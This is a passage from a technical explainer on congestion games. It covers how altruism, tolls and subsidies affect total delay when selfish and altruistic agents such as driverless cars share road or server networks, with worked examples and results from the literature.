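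An agent that joins the road has a delay of x + 1 there and slows x others by one unit each, so it perceives a cost of (1 + α)x + 1. An agent that leaves the road speeds up x − 1 others, which it counts as a benefit of α(x − 1). At equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone to its route in the best plan. Adding this condition up over all agents shows that the total delay at equilibrium is at most the sum, over all roads, of

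y · [(1 + α)x + 1] − α · x(x − 1)

For whole numbers x and y, this expression never exceeds

(5 + 4α)/3 · y² + (1 − α)/3 · x²

The road contributes y² to the total delay in the best plan and x² at equilibrium. If C is the total at equilibrium and C* is the lowest possible total, then

C ≤ (5 + 4α)/3 · C* + (1 − α)/3 · C

Moving the last term to the left and dividing gives the ratio (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). The examples with two and three agents reach it, so the bound is exact.

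### Marginal-cost tolls fail in the same way

With a finite number of agents, the marginal-cost toll on a road with x users is

(x − 1) · [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)]

This toll equals the delay that one user causes to the x − 1 others. As in nonatomic games, selfish drivers who pay it have the same equilibria as full altruists. In the example with two drivers, a driver who returned to the direct road would face a 2-hour delay and a toll worth another hour. The detour takes 3 hours and has no toll, because nobody shares its roads. Tolled drivers can therefore remain on the detour too.

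Paccagnan and colleagues calculated the price of anarchy under several kinds of toll. A *local* toll depends only on the road's delay function and, unless the toll is constant, on that road's traffic. A *global* toll can also depend on the rest of the network and on drivers' destinations. The degree is the highest power of x in the delay functions.

| Toll | Degree 1 (linear) | Degree 2 (quadratic) | Degree 3 (cubic) |
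|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 | 41.54 |
| Marginal-cost | 3.00 | 13.00 | 57.36 |
| Best constant local | 2.15 | 5.33 | 18.36 |
| Best local | 2.012 | 5.101 | 15.551 |
| Global, from earlier research | 2 | 5 | 15 |

In the worst case, marginal-cost tolls are worse than no tolls. The best local tolls nearly halve the ratio for quadratic delays and do almost as well as global tolls that require far more information.

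The best local tolls are very different from marginal-cost tolls. On a road with delay x, Paccagnan and colleagues' formula gives tolls of about 1.01, 1.02 and 1.06 for one, two and three users, while marginal-cost tolls would be 0, 1 and 2. A nearly constant toll on every road discourages long detours. In the example, the detour would take 3 hours and incur three tolls totaling about 3.04, while returning to the direct road would take 2 hours and incur one toll of about 1.02. The driver therefore returns to the direct road, which eliminates the bad equilibrium.

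Such a toll makes drivers give less weight to crowding, relative to the length of a route, than selfish drivers do without tolls. Kleer and Schäfer (2017) calculate this effect for constant tolls in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*. With linear delays, the best constant toll has the same effect as making each agent count about 0.625 of the other users on a road. In the formula for altruism, this is α ≈ −0.375, a mildly spiteful agent.

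The toll that protects against the worst equilibrium also raises the price of stability from 1.577 to 2.013. Designers of agents' objectives face a similar trade-off in coverage problems.

### Where altruism helps

Altruism moves the price of stability in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound of 2/(1 + α) for linear games, using a *potential*, a single quantity that falls whenever one agent makes a move that it prefers. On roads with delay x, the potential is

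(1 + α)/2 · total delay + (1 − α)/2 · number of road uses

where an agent that travels along three roads counts as three uses. The number of uses is never more than the total delay, so the potential always lies between (1 + α)/2 times the total delay and the total delay itself. The state with the lowest potential is an equilibrium. Its potential is no higher than that of the best plan, so its total delay is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum.

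For full altruists, the potential equals the total delay. The best plan is therefore an equilibrium, but so is any other state in which no driver can reduce the total delay by switching routes alone, such as the one with both drivers on the detours.

Kleer and Schäfer found the exact price of stability, which is lower than this bound except when agents are fully altruistic. The table compares it with the price of anarchy. The last column covers games in which every agent picks one resource from the same set, such as one of several servers.

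| Altruism level α | Price of anarchy | Price of stability | Price of anarchy, one resource from a common set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 1.33 |
| 1/4 | 2.67 | 1.38 | 1.23 |
| 1/2 | 2.80 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| 3/4 | 2.91 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When all agents choose one resource from a common set, altruism improves even the worst equilibrium, whose total delay is at most 4/(3 + α) times the optimum. For example, when the two large drivers on Pigou's roads are both on the short road, a selfish driver gains nothing by leaving. But leaving would cut the other driver's trip to half an hour, so any positive level of altruism is enough to make one of them leave. In these games, an agent can shift load directly from a crowded resource to any emptier one, so full altruists can't get stuck in a poor arrangement.

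Altruism can raise the price of anarchy even when each agent chooses a single resource, if the agents have different options. Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, notes that the price of anarchy can then be as high as in linear games generally. Kleer and Schäfer construct road networks where all drivers have the same origin and destination, yet the price of anarchy still comes arbitrarily close to (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). But altruism never raises the price of anarchy on a network with a common origin and destination if the network is *series-parallel*, meaning it is built only by joining roads end to end or side by side.

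Altruism also stops helping if agents give more weight to others than to themselves. Suppose two drivers can either share a short road or each take a separate 100-minute road. The delay on the short road, in minutes, equals the number of drivers on it, so sharing it takes them 4 minutes in total. If both ignore their own delay entirely, either would accept a 100-minute trip to save the other a minute, so every equilibrium has a total of at least 101 minutes. Bilò shows that as agents approach this extreme, even the price of stability grows without limit.

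### Shared costs and shared value

Altruism can do much more harm when agents split the cost of a facility. In Chen and colleagues' *cost-sharing games*, the users of each facility divide its fixed cost equally. The price of anarchy is n for n selfish agents and rises to n/(1 − α) when the agents have altruism level α.

For example, suppose ten agents with α = 1/2 share a server that costs 20, when one that costs 1 would work equally well. Each pays 2. An agent that switched alone would pay 1 and save 1, but the others would still need the expensive server, so the group's total would rise from 20 to 21. The agent weighs its own saving and the rise in the total equally, so it gains nothing by switching and stays. Full altruists would stay however expensive the server was, because no agent can shut it down alone. The best equilibrium again improves with altruism. For ten agents, the upper bound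 on the price of stability falls from 2.93 when they are selfish to 1.96 at α = 1/2 and 1 at α = 1.

In *utility games*, agents choose resources to produce a submodular total value, as in the camera problem. At every level of altruism, the best plan can be worth up to twice the worst equilibrium. Chen and colleagues show this with two agents and two items, each worth 1 to the group. The first agent can take either item, and the second can take item 1 or nothing. If the first takes item 1 and the second takes nothing, the total is 1. The total would be 2 if the first took item 2 and the second took item 1, but neither agent can raise the total by moving alone, so caring about it gives neither a reason to move first.

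### Which equilibrium do agents reach?

The agents may never reach the worst equilibrium. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik show that games with linear delay functions still have a potential function when they include altruists, so agents who take turns making moves they prefer always reach an equilibrium. With other delay functions, an equilibrium in which no agent randomises may not exist.

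Where the agents settle can depend on who moves first. Take the two fully altruistic drivers again, with direct roads that are 1% slower. One starts on a direct road and the other on a detour, for a total of 6.04. If the driver on the detour moves first, both end up on direct roads, with a total of 2.02. If the driver on the direct road moves first, that driver switches to a detour because this lowers the total to 6.02, and then neither driver can lower it further by switching alone.

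A designer who can choose the starting point can limit this risk. Full altruists who take turns never raise the total delay, because each moves only when doing so lowers it. So if selfish agents have settled, making them fully altruistic won't increase the total. Partial altruists can increase it, but because their moves always lower the potential, the total can't end up more than 2/(1 + α) times its starting value. At α = 1/2, it can rise by at most a third.

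This protection works only if the agents take turns. If the two large drivers leave Pigou's short road at the same time to help each other, they both end up on the long road and the total is unchanged. Both then have a reason to return, and they could go back and forth indefinitely.

Chen and colleagues also cover agents that keep learning without settling. They assume that each agent's average *regret* shrinks to zero, meaning that in hindsight no single fixed choice would have been noticeably better by the agent's own altruistic measure. The group's average total delay then ends up at most (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) times the optimum. We can't tell from this bound whether the learners will find a good equilibrium or a bad one.

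Learners that randomise can also lose some of the benefit of altruism. If ten agents each pick one of ten identical roads at random, their total delay averages 19, compared with 10 if each had its own road. Even a full altruist has no reason to stop randomising, because every road gives the same expected total delay while the others choose at random.

The worst cases also matter less when there are many agents. Paccagnan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of agents grows on a fixed network. Since full altruists respond as tolled drivers do, thousands of cars in one city should come close to the nonatomic result, where equal altruism is safe. A few delivery fleets that each route their vehicles as a block, or eleven coding agents sharing one access key, are too few for us to rely on that result.

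## What happens when altruistic and selfish agents share a network

Considerate driverless cars would have to share the road with people looking for the quickest route. Most of the nonatomic results so far assume that every driver is equally altruistic. In a mixed population, selfish drivers can move into the space that altruists leave, so altruism may fail to reduce the total delay or even increase it.

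### Parallel roads open to everyone

A minority of altruists helps a lot on Pigou's two roads. Selfish drivers all take the short road, while full altruists take the one-hour road as long as more than half of the traffic is on the short one. If 10% of drivers are full altruists, total delay falls from 1 to 0.91, which removes 36% of the avoidable delay. If half of all drivers are full altruists, traffic reaches the split with the least total delay.

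But if the long road takes only half an hour, turning half of the drivers into full altruists saves no time. When all drivers are selfish, they split evenly between the two roads, and everyone travels for half an hour. When half are full altruists, the altruists all take the long road, the selfish drivers all take the short one, and everyone still travels for half an hour. Average travel time would be lowest with only a quarter of the traffic on the short road, but a selfish driver replaces every altruist who leaves it. If every driver had an altruism level of 1/2 instead, a third of them would take the short road, and 89% of the avoidable delay would disappear.

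*Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) gives a general bound for parallel roads. When delays are linear and a share r of drivers is selfish while the rest are fully altruistic, total delay is at most 4/(4 − r) times the optimum. The half-hour example reaches this bound, at 8/7. For a given average level of altruism, the paper's guarantee is weakest when some drivers are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, and strongest when everyone is equally altruistic.

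*Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* shows that, on parallel roads with any convex delays, the ratio is at most 1 divided by the average altruism level. Brown cites another result that altruists never increase total delay on such roads if everyone can use every road.

This guarantee does not hold on other networks. Chen and colleagues note that if even a few drivers are completely selfish, total delay can be arbitrarily many times the optimum. But *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* shows that if every driver has an altruism level of at least β, total delay is at most 1/β times the optimum on any network. If everyone has the same β and delays are linear, the limit is 4/(3 + 2β − β²), or about 1.07 for β = 1/2. Car manufacturers could set a minimum β for their own cars, but not for human drivers on the same roads.

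### Three roads that altruists make worse

The *perversity index* is the worst-case ratio of total cost with an intervention to total cost without it, so a value above 1 means the intervention can do harm. Brown calculates it for populations in which some drivers are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish. The roads are joined end to end or side by side (a series-parallel network), but altruistic and selfish drivers may have different routes available.

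Three parallel roads with linear delays and an even split of drivers are enough to produce the worst case. Road A always takes 2 hours, road B takes 2x hours when it carries a share x of the traffic, and road C always takes 1 hour. Half of the drivers can use only A and B, perhaps because their cars are not allowed on C. The other half can use all three.

If everyone is selfish, the restricted drivers take B and the others take C. Each road takes an hour, so the total is 1, which is the lowest possible.

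Now make the restricted drivers altruistic. On B, they count the delay of 2x and the harm of another 2x, which add up to 2 hours when x = 1/2. They are therefore willing to take A, which also takes 2 hours but delays nobody. The selfish drivers then move from C to B, where they still travel for an hour. The total rises to

1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 1 = 1.5

The altruists each lose an hour to free up space on B, and the selfish drivers who fill it save no time. The example doesn't depend on the tie between A and B. If A took 1.99 hours, the altruists would strictly prefer it, and the total would be 1.495.

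For delays that are polynomials of degree p, with a selfish share r, Brown proves that the perversity index is

1 + p · min(r, 1 − r)

The possible harm is greatest when half the agents are altruistic and half are selfish. For linear delays it reaches 1.5, higher than the price of anarchy when everyone is selfish, which is 4/3. For delays of degree 4 it reaches 3, compared with a price of anarchy of about 2.15.

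When most drivers are selfish, the bound follows from what each type can lose. Suppose that everyone travels for T hours in the all-selfish equilibrium. On a series-parallel network, the drivers who stay selfish don't lose time on average when others become altruistic, so they still average at most T. An altruist accepts a longer route only if its delay is no greater than the marginal cost of the alternative, which is at most p + 1 times the alternative's delay. Altruists therefore travel for at most (p + 1)T, and the total is at most

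r · T + (1 − r) · (p + 1) · T = [1 + p(1 − r)] · T

A separate argument gives the limit 1 + pr, which is lower when most drivers are altruists.

The altruists in the example go wrong because they treat everyone else's route as fixed. If an altruist returned to B while the selfish drivers were there, the total would not fall. But if a fleet operator committed all the altruists to B in advance, the selfish drivers would have no reason to join them, and the total would stay at 1. Central control doesn't help without this commitment. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) proves that if delays are convex and the operator and the human drivers choose simultaneously, a centrally routed fleet has the same equilibria as independent altruists.

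### When altruism can't hurt

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that replacing selfish drivers with altruists never increases total delay on a series-parallel network if both types of driver can use every open route and every route that the roads physically allow is open. Brown's earlier result, which seems to contradict this, doesn't make those two assumptions.

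Brown's example violates the first assumption, because altruists can't use road C. If they could, they would take C instead of A, and the total would stay at 1.

An example from Hill and Brown shows why the second assumption matters. Two units of traffic make a trip in two stages. Each stage offers a busy road, which takes as many hours as it has units of traffic, and a quiet road, which always takes one hour. A turn ban stops anyone from taking both quiet roads. A separate bypass takes 3 hours. These delays reproduce the paper's totals.

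If everyone is selfish, one unit of traffic takes a busy road and then a quiet one, and the other unit does the reverse. Each trip takes 2 hours, for a total of 4. If half of the drivers become altruists, they are willing to take the bypass, because its marginal cost is 3, the same as that of either mixed route. The selfish drivers then take both busy roads and still travel for 2 hours, but the total rises to 5. Without the turn ban, the altruists would take both quiet roads and the total would be 4.

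Few city networks meet all of these conditions. Streets cross in ways that are not series-parallel, and drivers with different origins and destinations have different routes available. The theorem is therefore most useful for a single corridor, or for parallel servers that accept requests from any agent.

### When a few more cooperators make things worse

Altruists can also do harm outside road networks. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study large populations in which everyone chooses between two actions. They find that altruists can do harm only if there are enough of them and total welfare is a convex function of the share of agents choosing an action, meaning that each additional agent who chooses it adds more welfare than the last, or subtracts less.

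In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 22. When a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

18u² − 17u + 20

The average payoff is 20 if nobody cooperates and 21 if everyone does, but it falls to about 16 when 47% cooperate. Selfish agents always defect. If fewer than 47% of agents are altruists, the altruists defect too, because cooperating would lower the average. With more altruists, 47% cooperation becomes an equilibrium, where the average payoff is a fifth lower than if everyone were selfish.

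That equilibrium is fragile, because one more cooperator would give the remaining altruists a reason to join. But the harm can persist even if all the altruists cooperate. If they make up half of the population, the average is still only 16, and none of them can improve it by defecting alone. By the formula, their joint cooperation improves the average only if they make up more than 94% of the population.

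Congestion usually works the other way, because each additional driver on a road does more harm than the last. With two parallel roads and linear delays, welfare is concave, and altruists can't lower it.

### How much harm is likely?

The perversity index describes the worst-case network, so it doesn't show how often altruists do harm on ordinary ones. Yi and Wei derive conditions for a given network. If every route takes equally long when empty and all delays rise with the same power of traffic, adding altruists has no effect, because altruistic and selfish agents rank the routes in the same order. Altruists also never increase total delay on a network made of sets of parallel roads joined end to end.

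The numerical example is a six-road network based on Braess's paradox, with a direct road added to the usual five. In the first version, total delay falls overall as the share of altruists rises, though it stays flat over some ranges. In the second version, the direct road is slower, and total delay rises as the share of altruists grows from zero to about 5%.

With the paper's delay functions, the rise is less than 0.1% of total delay, while full adoption would cut the total by nearly 7%. The first altruists take the direct road because this would reduce total delay if nobody else changed route. But the selfish drivers change route in response, which turns the saving into a slight loss. One network is not enough to establish what is typical, but in this one the harm at low adoption is negligible compared with the later gain.

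### Simulated fleets in real cities

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic on the street networks of Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France. Driverless cars learned their routes over 10,000 simulated days. Each car's reward counted its own travel time plus a weight times the delay it caused others, which the researchers measured by rerunning the day without that car.

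The table gives results for Ingolstadt, where 40% of 1,035 vehicles were driverless. Changes are relative to average travel times before the driverless cars arrived.

| Weight on others' delay | Human drivers | Driverless cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |

A small social weight therefore helped both groups. At a weight of 0.2, human drivers did slightly better still, but the overall improvement fell to about 0.4%. At 0.5, overall travel times got worse again. These differences are small, and the overall figures varied by about 0.4 percentage points across three repetitions. However, Psarou and colleagues report the same pattern in both cities and at every adoption rate they tested.

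They also gave the social reward only to the 40% of driverless cars whose route choices most affected total travel time. This kept about two thirds of the additional overall improvement and required about 40% fewer extra simulations.

The human drivers' habits were fixed before the driverless cars began to learn, so these experiments don't test the displacement in Brown's example, and displacement can't explain the poor results at higher weights. With those habits fixed, a fleet that coordinated perfectly to minimise total delay could not do worse overall than a selfish one. The cars probably struggled to learn from the social reward or got stuck in a poor combination of routes.

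Human drivers did adapt in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*. Some drivers' journeys took longer, while others' were unaffected or took less time, depending on where they started and where they were going.

### What to do at 10%, 50% and 90% adoption

A designer can limit the risk by giving cars a lower altruism level. The table compares how much this helps on Pigou's roads with how much it could hurt on a version of Brown's three roads. In each row, road A has the longest delay that the altruists would accept, and road B's slope is adjusted to the mix of drivers. All delays are linear or constant.

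| Share of altruistic cars | Their altruism level | Avoidable delay removed on Pigou's roads | Delay added on the three roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 33% | 1% |
| 10% | 1 | 36% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 33% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 89% | 25% |
| 50% | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 89% | 5% |
| 90% | 1 | 100% | 10% |

At 10% adoption, a low altruism level is the better choice. On Pigou's roads, a level of 0.1 does almost as well as full altruism because there are too few altruists to fully relieve congestion on the short road. On the three roads, it carries a tenth of the risk of full altruism.

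The choice is hardest at 50%, because both the possible gain and the possible harm are large. Full altruism is safe if the network is series-parallel and the cars can use every route. Otherwise, designers should first simulate how human drivers would respond, and look for routes that the altruists need but can't use. In Brown's example, opening road C to the altruistic cars would prevent the harm without making them selfish. If one company runs the whole fleet, it can also commit to routes in advance, based on how it predicts other drivers will react.

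At 90% adoption, full altruism is a reasonable default, because the few remaining selfish drivers can do only limited harm and a fully altruistic population would be optimal. But the standard delay function for road traffic usually has an exponent of 4. At both 10% and 90% adoption, this raises Brown's worst case from 10% to 40%. Designers should therefore pay most attention to roads near capacity, where a small shift in traffic changes delays the most.

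## Setting tolls or altruism without knowing how agents respond

The comparisons so far mostly assume that agents respond as the designer planned. In practice, a manufacturer might aim for an altruism level of 0.5 and produce cars that behave as if it were 0.2. A toll collector might not know how sensitive drivers are to tolls. Both face the same equation. On a road with traffic x and delay ℓ(x), an agent perceives a cost of

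ℓ(x) + m · x · ℓ′(x)

where x · ℓ′(x) is the harm to others and m is a multiplier that the designer doesn't know. For an altruist who pays no toll, m is the altruism level α. For a selfish driver who pays k times the marginal-cost toll, m is k · s, where s is the driver's toll sensitivity. Brown and Marden, in *Fundamental Limits of Locally-Computed Incentives in Network Routing*, use this equivalence to apply results about tolls to altruists.

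Traffic reaches the best pattern if m = 1 for everyone. A toll can easily push m above 1, but altruism does so only if an agent cares more about a stranger's time than about its owner's.

### A toll that hedges between two errors

Suppose toll sensitivities could lie anywhere between S_L and S_U. On Pigou's roads, if drivers count the harm they cause others m times, a share 1/(1 + m) of them takes the short road. Replacing m with 1/m changes this share to m/(1 + m), which is equally far from the ideal of 1/2 but on the other side. Total delay depends only on that distance, so drivers who count the harm three times waste as much time as drivers who count a third of it.

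The safest toll makes the two extremes equally bad. The least sensitive drivers have m = k · S_L and the most sensitive have m = k · S_U. Their errors match when k · S_L = 1/(k · S_U), so

k = 1/√(S_L · S_U)

With sensitivities from 1 to 10, k is about 0.32. The short road then carries 76% of drivers if they all have a sensitivity of 1, and 24% if they all have a sensitivity of 10. Total delay is about 0.817 in both cases, and a mixed population can't do worse because its share on the short road falls between those two values. The unscaled toll, with k = 1, minimizes total delay when every driver has a sensitivity of 1. When every driver has a sensitivity of 10, it leaves only 9% on the short road and total delay rises to 0.917.

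Brown and Marden, in *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, prove that this k gives the best guarantee for any number of parallel roads with linear delays, provided that every road carries some traffic before the tolls. They describe each type of driver by z = 1/(1 + k · s). Total delay is a convex function of these values, so it is highest when every driver is at one end of the range or the other. They then show that a mixture of the two ends is never worse than having everyone at the same end. The price of anarchy is

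4/3 · [1 − √q/(1 + √q)²]

where q = S_L/S_U. On Pigou's roads, the scaled toll removes at least 89% of the avoidable delay if sensitivities vary fourfold, 73% if they vary tenfold and 33% if they vary a hundredfold.

A builder can hedge in the same way. If training could give an agent anything from one to ten times the intended weight on others' delay, the builder should aim for a weight of about 0.32 instead of 1. But if the weight can't exceed 1, there is no reason to aim below 1 on parallel roads. Brown and Marden show that total delay there is never higher than if every agent had the lowest weight in the population.

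### When tolls do harm

The condition that every road already carries traffic matters. If Pigou's long road took two hours instead of one, then without a toll all drivers would take the short road, which would be optimal. With the scaled toll, drivers with a sensitivity of 10 would face a cost of 4.16x on the short road, and more than half of them would take the two-hour road. Total travel time would rise from 1 to 1.27.

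*Utilizing Information Optimally to Influence Distributed Network Routing* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2019) calculates a smaller toll for two-road networks where one road may be empty. When sensitivities range from 1 to 10, k falls to 0.23, and the guarantee weakens from within 9% of the optimum to within 17.6%.

To rule out harm on every parallel network, a toll-setter using a scaled marginal-cost toll has to be even more cautious and keep k at or below 1/S_U, so that even the most sensitive drivers don't overreact. In the example, k would be 0.1, and the toll would guarantee removing only 33% of the avoidable delay on Pigou's roads instead of 73%.

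On more complex networks, even this precaution fails. In the two-stage trip with a turn ban and a three-hour bypass, altruists raised total delay from 4 to 5. Marginal-cost tolls can do the same if half the drivers have a sensitivity of 1 and the rest ignore tolls, because the drivers who respond behave just like the altruists. If all drivers had the same sensitivity, anywhere from 0 to 1, the total would stay at 4.

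Tolls can do harm even if no driver ignores them completely. If the quiet roads take 1.125 hours instead of 1, and half of the drivers have a sensitivity of 1/8, the tolls raise the total from 4.5 to 5.

Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, study tolls that depend only on a road's own delay function and traffic. They prove that if some drivers may be almost indifferent to tolls, every such toll that improves the price of anarchy must increase total delay on some network.

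The proof starts with small networks on which selfish drivers already choose the best routes. A harmless toll must leave their choices unchanged, which rules out everything except tolls of the form

κ₁ · ℓ(x) + κ₂ · x · ℓ′(x)

If κ₂ is zero, the toll is proportional to delay, so nobody changes route. For any positive κ₂, Brown and Marden construct a version of the two-stage network in which the bypass is just short enough to attract the most sensitive drivers and the toll increases total delay.

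They also find a conflict between two goals a toll-setter might have. Suppose all drivers respond alike to tolls, but the toll-setter doesn't know how strongly, and the tolls have an upper limit. The toll with the best price of anarchy then performs worst on networks where it increases delay.

These results show the risk of applying one formula everywhere. A city has a map of its roads and can simulate a toll before introducing it, but the operator of a computer network whose connections change every hour may not have time to do so.

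### Tolls large enough to overcome the uncertainty

If every driver responds at least a little, very large tolls can make differences in sensitivity almost irrelevant. Brown and Marden, in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, propose charging κ times the sum of a road's delay and its marginal-cost toll:

κ · [ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)]

A driver with sensitivity s then perceives a total cost of

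(1 + sκ) · ℓ(x) + sκ · x · ℓ′(x)

Dividing by 1 + sκ doesn't change which route is cheapest, so the driver's multiplier is

m = sκ/(1 + sκ)

As κ grows, m approaches 1 without exceeding it for every driver with a positive sensitivity, so total delay approaches the optimum on any nonatomic network with smooth, convex delays. The toll-setter doesn't need to know the network's layout, the demand or the drivers' sensitivities. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which allows sensitivities arbitrarily close to zero. For any given κ, a driver whose sensitivity is low enough still has an m close to zero.

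The table compares tolls on Pigou's roads when sensitivities range from 1 to 10.

| Toll | Charge on short road | Charge on long road | Highest possible total delay | Avoidable delay removed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Marginal-cost | x | 0 | 0.917 | 33% |
| Scaled marginal-cost | 0.32x | 0 | 0.817 | 73% |
| Marginal-cost plus a fixed charge | x | 0.29 | 0.771 | 92% |
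| Universal, κ = 1 | 2x | 1 | 0.778 | 89% |
| Universal, κ = 10 | 20x | 10 | 0.751 | Over 99% |

The universal toll is expensive. With κ = 10, even drivers on the long road pay 10 units. The least sensitive drivers dislike this as much as ten extra hours of travel, and the most sensitive as much as a hundred. Many drivers would stay at home, but the model assumes that everyone travels. Brown and Marden acknowledge that such tolls may be politically impossible.

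The fixed charge in the fourth row provides a slightly better guarantee than the universal toll with κ = 1, and drivers pay far less. It comes from their formula for the best toll under an upper limit, which applies to parallel roads with linear delays that all carry traffic when there are no tolls. The charge of 0.29 on the uncrowded road stops the most sensitive drivers from abandoning the short road.

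Large tolls are also riskier in atomic games, where there are a small number of large agents, because they make each agent act almost like a full altruist. This can make the worst equilibrium even worse.

### Agents that put the total far above their own payoff

An agent with prosociality weight λ has an altruism level α of λ/(1 + λ), which is the universal toll's formula with λ in place of sκ. A builder can therefore make up for imprecise training by aiming for a very large λ. If training could produce any λ from 10 to 100, α would still be between 0.91 and 0.99, and total delay on Pigou's roads would be within 0.1% of the optimum.

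Nobody has to pay a toll, but the agent's owner can lose time. With λ = 1, an agent accepts an hour of delay only if this saves others at least two hours in total. With λ = 10, saving them 66 minutes is enough. People who want a car that puts its passengers first therefore have little reason to buy an altruistic one.

A large target also helps only if training makes every agent care at least a little about the total. Huang and colleagues estimated λ to be zero for three of the five language models they tested, and multiplying it by ten would leave it at zero. If some agents remain selfish while others become almost fully altruistic, total delay can increase on some networks, as it can when agents respond very unevenly to tolls.

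### Paying drivers instead of charging them

An operator could pay drivers to take the long road instead of charging them for the short one. Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games*, compare the two when neither may exceed a fixed share of a road's delay. Subsidies do better if all drivers respond alike and the operator knows how they respond. When delays are linear and the cap is half the delay, the best subsidy minimizes total delay on every nonatomic network, while the best toll based on a road's own delay function guarantees a total within about 7% of that minimum.

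This advantage comes partly from how the paper defines the limit. At the best split on Pigou's roads, the toll and the subsidy are each worth half an hour, and each applies to half of the drivers. But half an hour is the entire delay on the short road, where drivers pay the toll, and only half of the delay on the long road, where they receive the subsidy, so the limit is stricter for the toll.

Subsidies do worse when sensitivities vary. Suppose the operator pays b to each driver on the long road. A driver with sensitivity s values this at s · b hours. If all drivers have the same sensitivity, a share s · b of them takes the long road, or all of them if s · b is more than 1. A tenfold difference in sensitivity can therefore cause a tenfold difference in the number of drivers who switch. For sensitivities from 1 to 10, the best payment is 1/11 of a unit, which moves between 9% and 91% of drivers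 to the long road, depending on their sensitivity. Total delay can be as high as 0.917.

The scaled toll moves between 24% and 76% because it falls as drivers leave the short road, which limits any overreaction. A fixed toll of 1/11 on the short road would do no better than the subsidy.

Ferguson and colleagues prove that no subsidy based only on a road's own delay function can eliminate the effect of differing sensitivities, no matter how much the operator pays. Large enough tolls can. For parallel roads with linear delays, the best toll and the best subsidy give equal guarantees when the limit is 1/S_U of a road's delay, or a tenth of it in this example. Subsidies do better when the limit is lower, and tolls do better when it is higher.

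### What better information is worth

A toll-setter could also reduce the uncertainty. Ferguson and colleagues calculated how much different kinds of information would help on two-road networks with linear delays and sensitivities from 1 to 10. Each figure in the table is for the worst case under the best scaled marginal-cost toll for that information.

| What the toll-setter knows | Total delay relative to the optimum |
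|---|---|
| Nothing, and sets no toll | 1.333 |
| The range of sensitivities | 1.176 |
| The range and the average sensitivity | 1.139 |
| The range and the network | 1.090 |
| The range, the average and the network | 1.049 |
| Every driver's sensitivity and the network | 1.000 |

In the worst case, knowing the network reduces the excess delay more than twice as much as knowing drivers' average sensitivity to tolls. A toll-setter who knows the network can set a toll to zero when it would only push sensitive drivers onto a road that nobody should use.

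The average sensitivity is more useful when it is close to either end of the range. If the average is 1 and nobody can be below 1, every driver's sensitivity is exactly 1, and a single toll is optimal on any of these networks. An average near the middle could describe either a uniform population or a sharply divided one. The calculations cover only two roads, so the ranking might change on a city's network.

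### Which mistake is easier to correct?

A toll-setter can infer drivers' sensitivity to tolls from how traffic responds. Suppose drivers on Pigou's roads all have the same unknown sensitivity, and 76% of them take the short road under the scaled toll. Since 1/(1 + m) is 0.76, m must be about 0.32, so their sensitivity is 1. The toll-setter can then raise k to 1 and reach the best split after one correction. Mixed populations are harder to infer, because different mixtures can produce the same traffic under one toll.

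*Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (2022) describes a method that adjusts tolls using only the past traffic on each road, which sensors in the road surface can already measure. The method doesn't require knowing where drivers are going or how much they value their time. Fujishima's adaptive tolls do require knowing how the value of time is distributed among drivers, but he suggests that planners could estimate this from wage data.

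Actual tolls are often less flexible. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) points out that the tolls in New York City and on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge don't adjust when demand or road capacity changes unexpectedly. An operator with good data may still have to wait for permission to change the price.

How easily a builder can correct an agent's altruism depends on where it comes from. A manufacturer can change α with an update if it is a number in a car's routing software. But if a language model's concern for others comes from training, the developer has to retrain the model and measure its behavior again, perhaps in many settings.

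An operator who can vary a toll can use it to measure agents' altruism and compensate if that altruism was misjudged. Suppose identical cars on Pigou's roads add any toll in full to their other costs. If 80% take the short road when there is no toll, their altruism level is 1/4. If a toll of x/2 then reduces that share to 57%, m has risen from 0.25 to 0.75, so their toll sensitivity is 1. Raising the toll to 3x/4 brings m to 1 and traffic to the best split, without changing the cars. This experiment measures the cars' response to traffic more reliably than their motives, because they might avoid the short road for reasons other than altruism, such as a preference for wide roads.

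## Who gains when selfish agents meet altruists, and altruism limited to one group

When half of the drivers on Pigou's two roads are fully altruistic and half are selfish, total delay is as low as it can be, but the altruists spend an hour on the long road while the selfish drivers spend half an hour on the short one. With only selfish drivers, everyone would travel for an hour, so the selfish drivers get the whole saving.

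The table gives average trip times in minutes for other mixtures, assuming that altruists take turns on the short road when it has room for only some of them.

| Share of altruists | Altruists | Selfish drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 54.6 |
| 25% | 60 | 45 | 48.8 |
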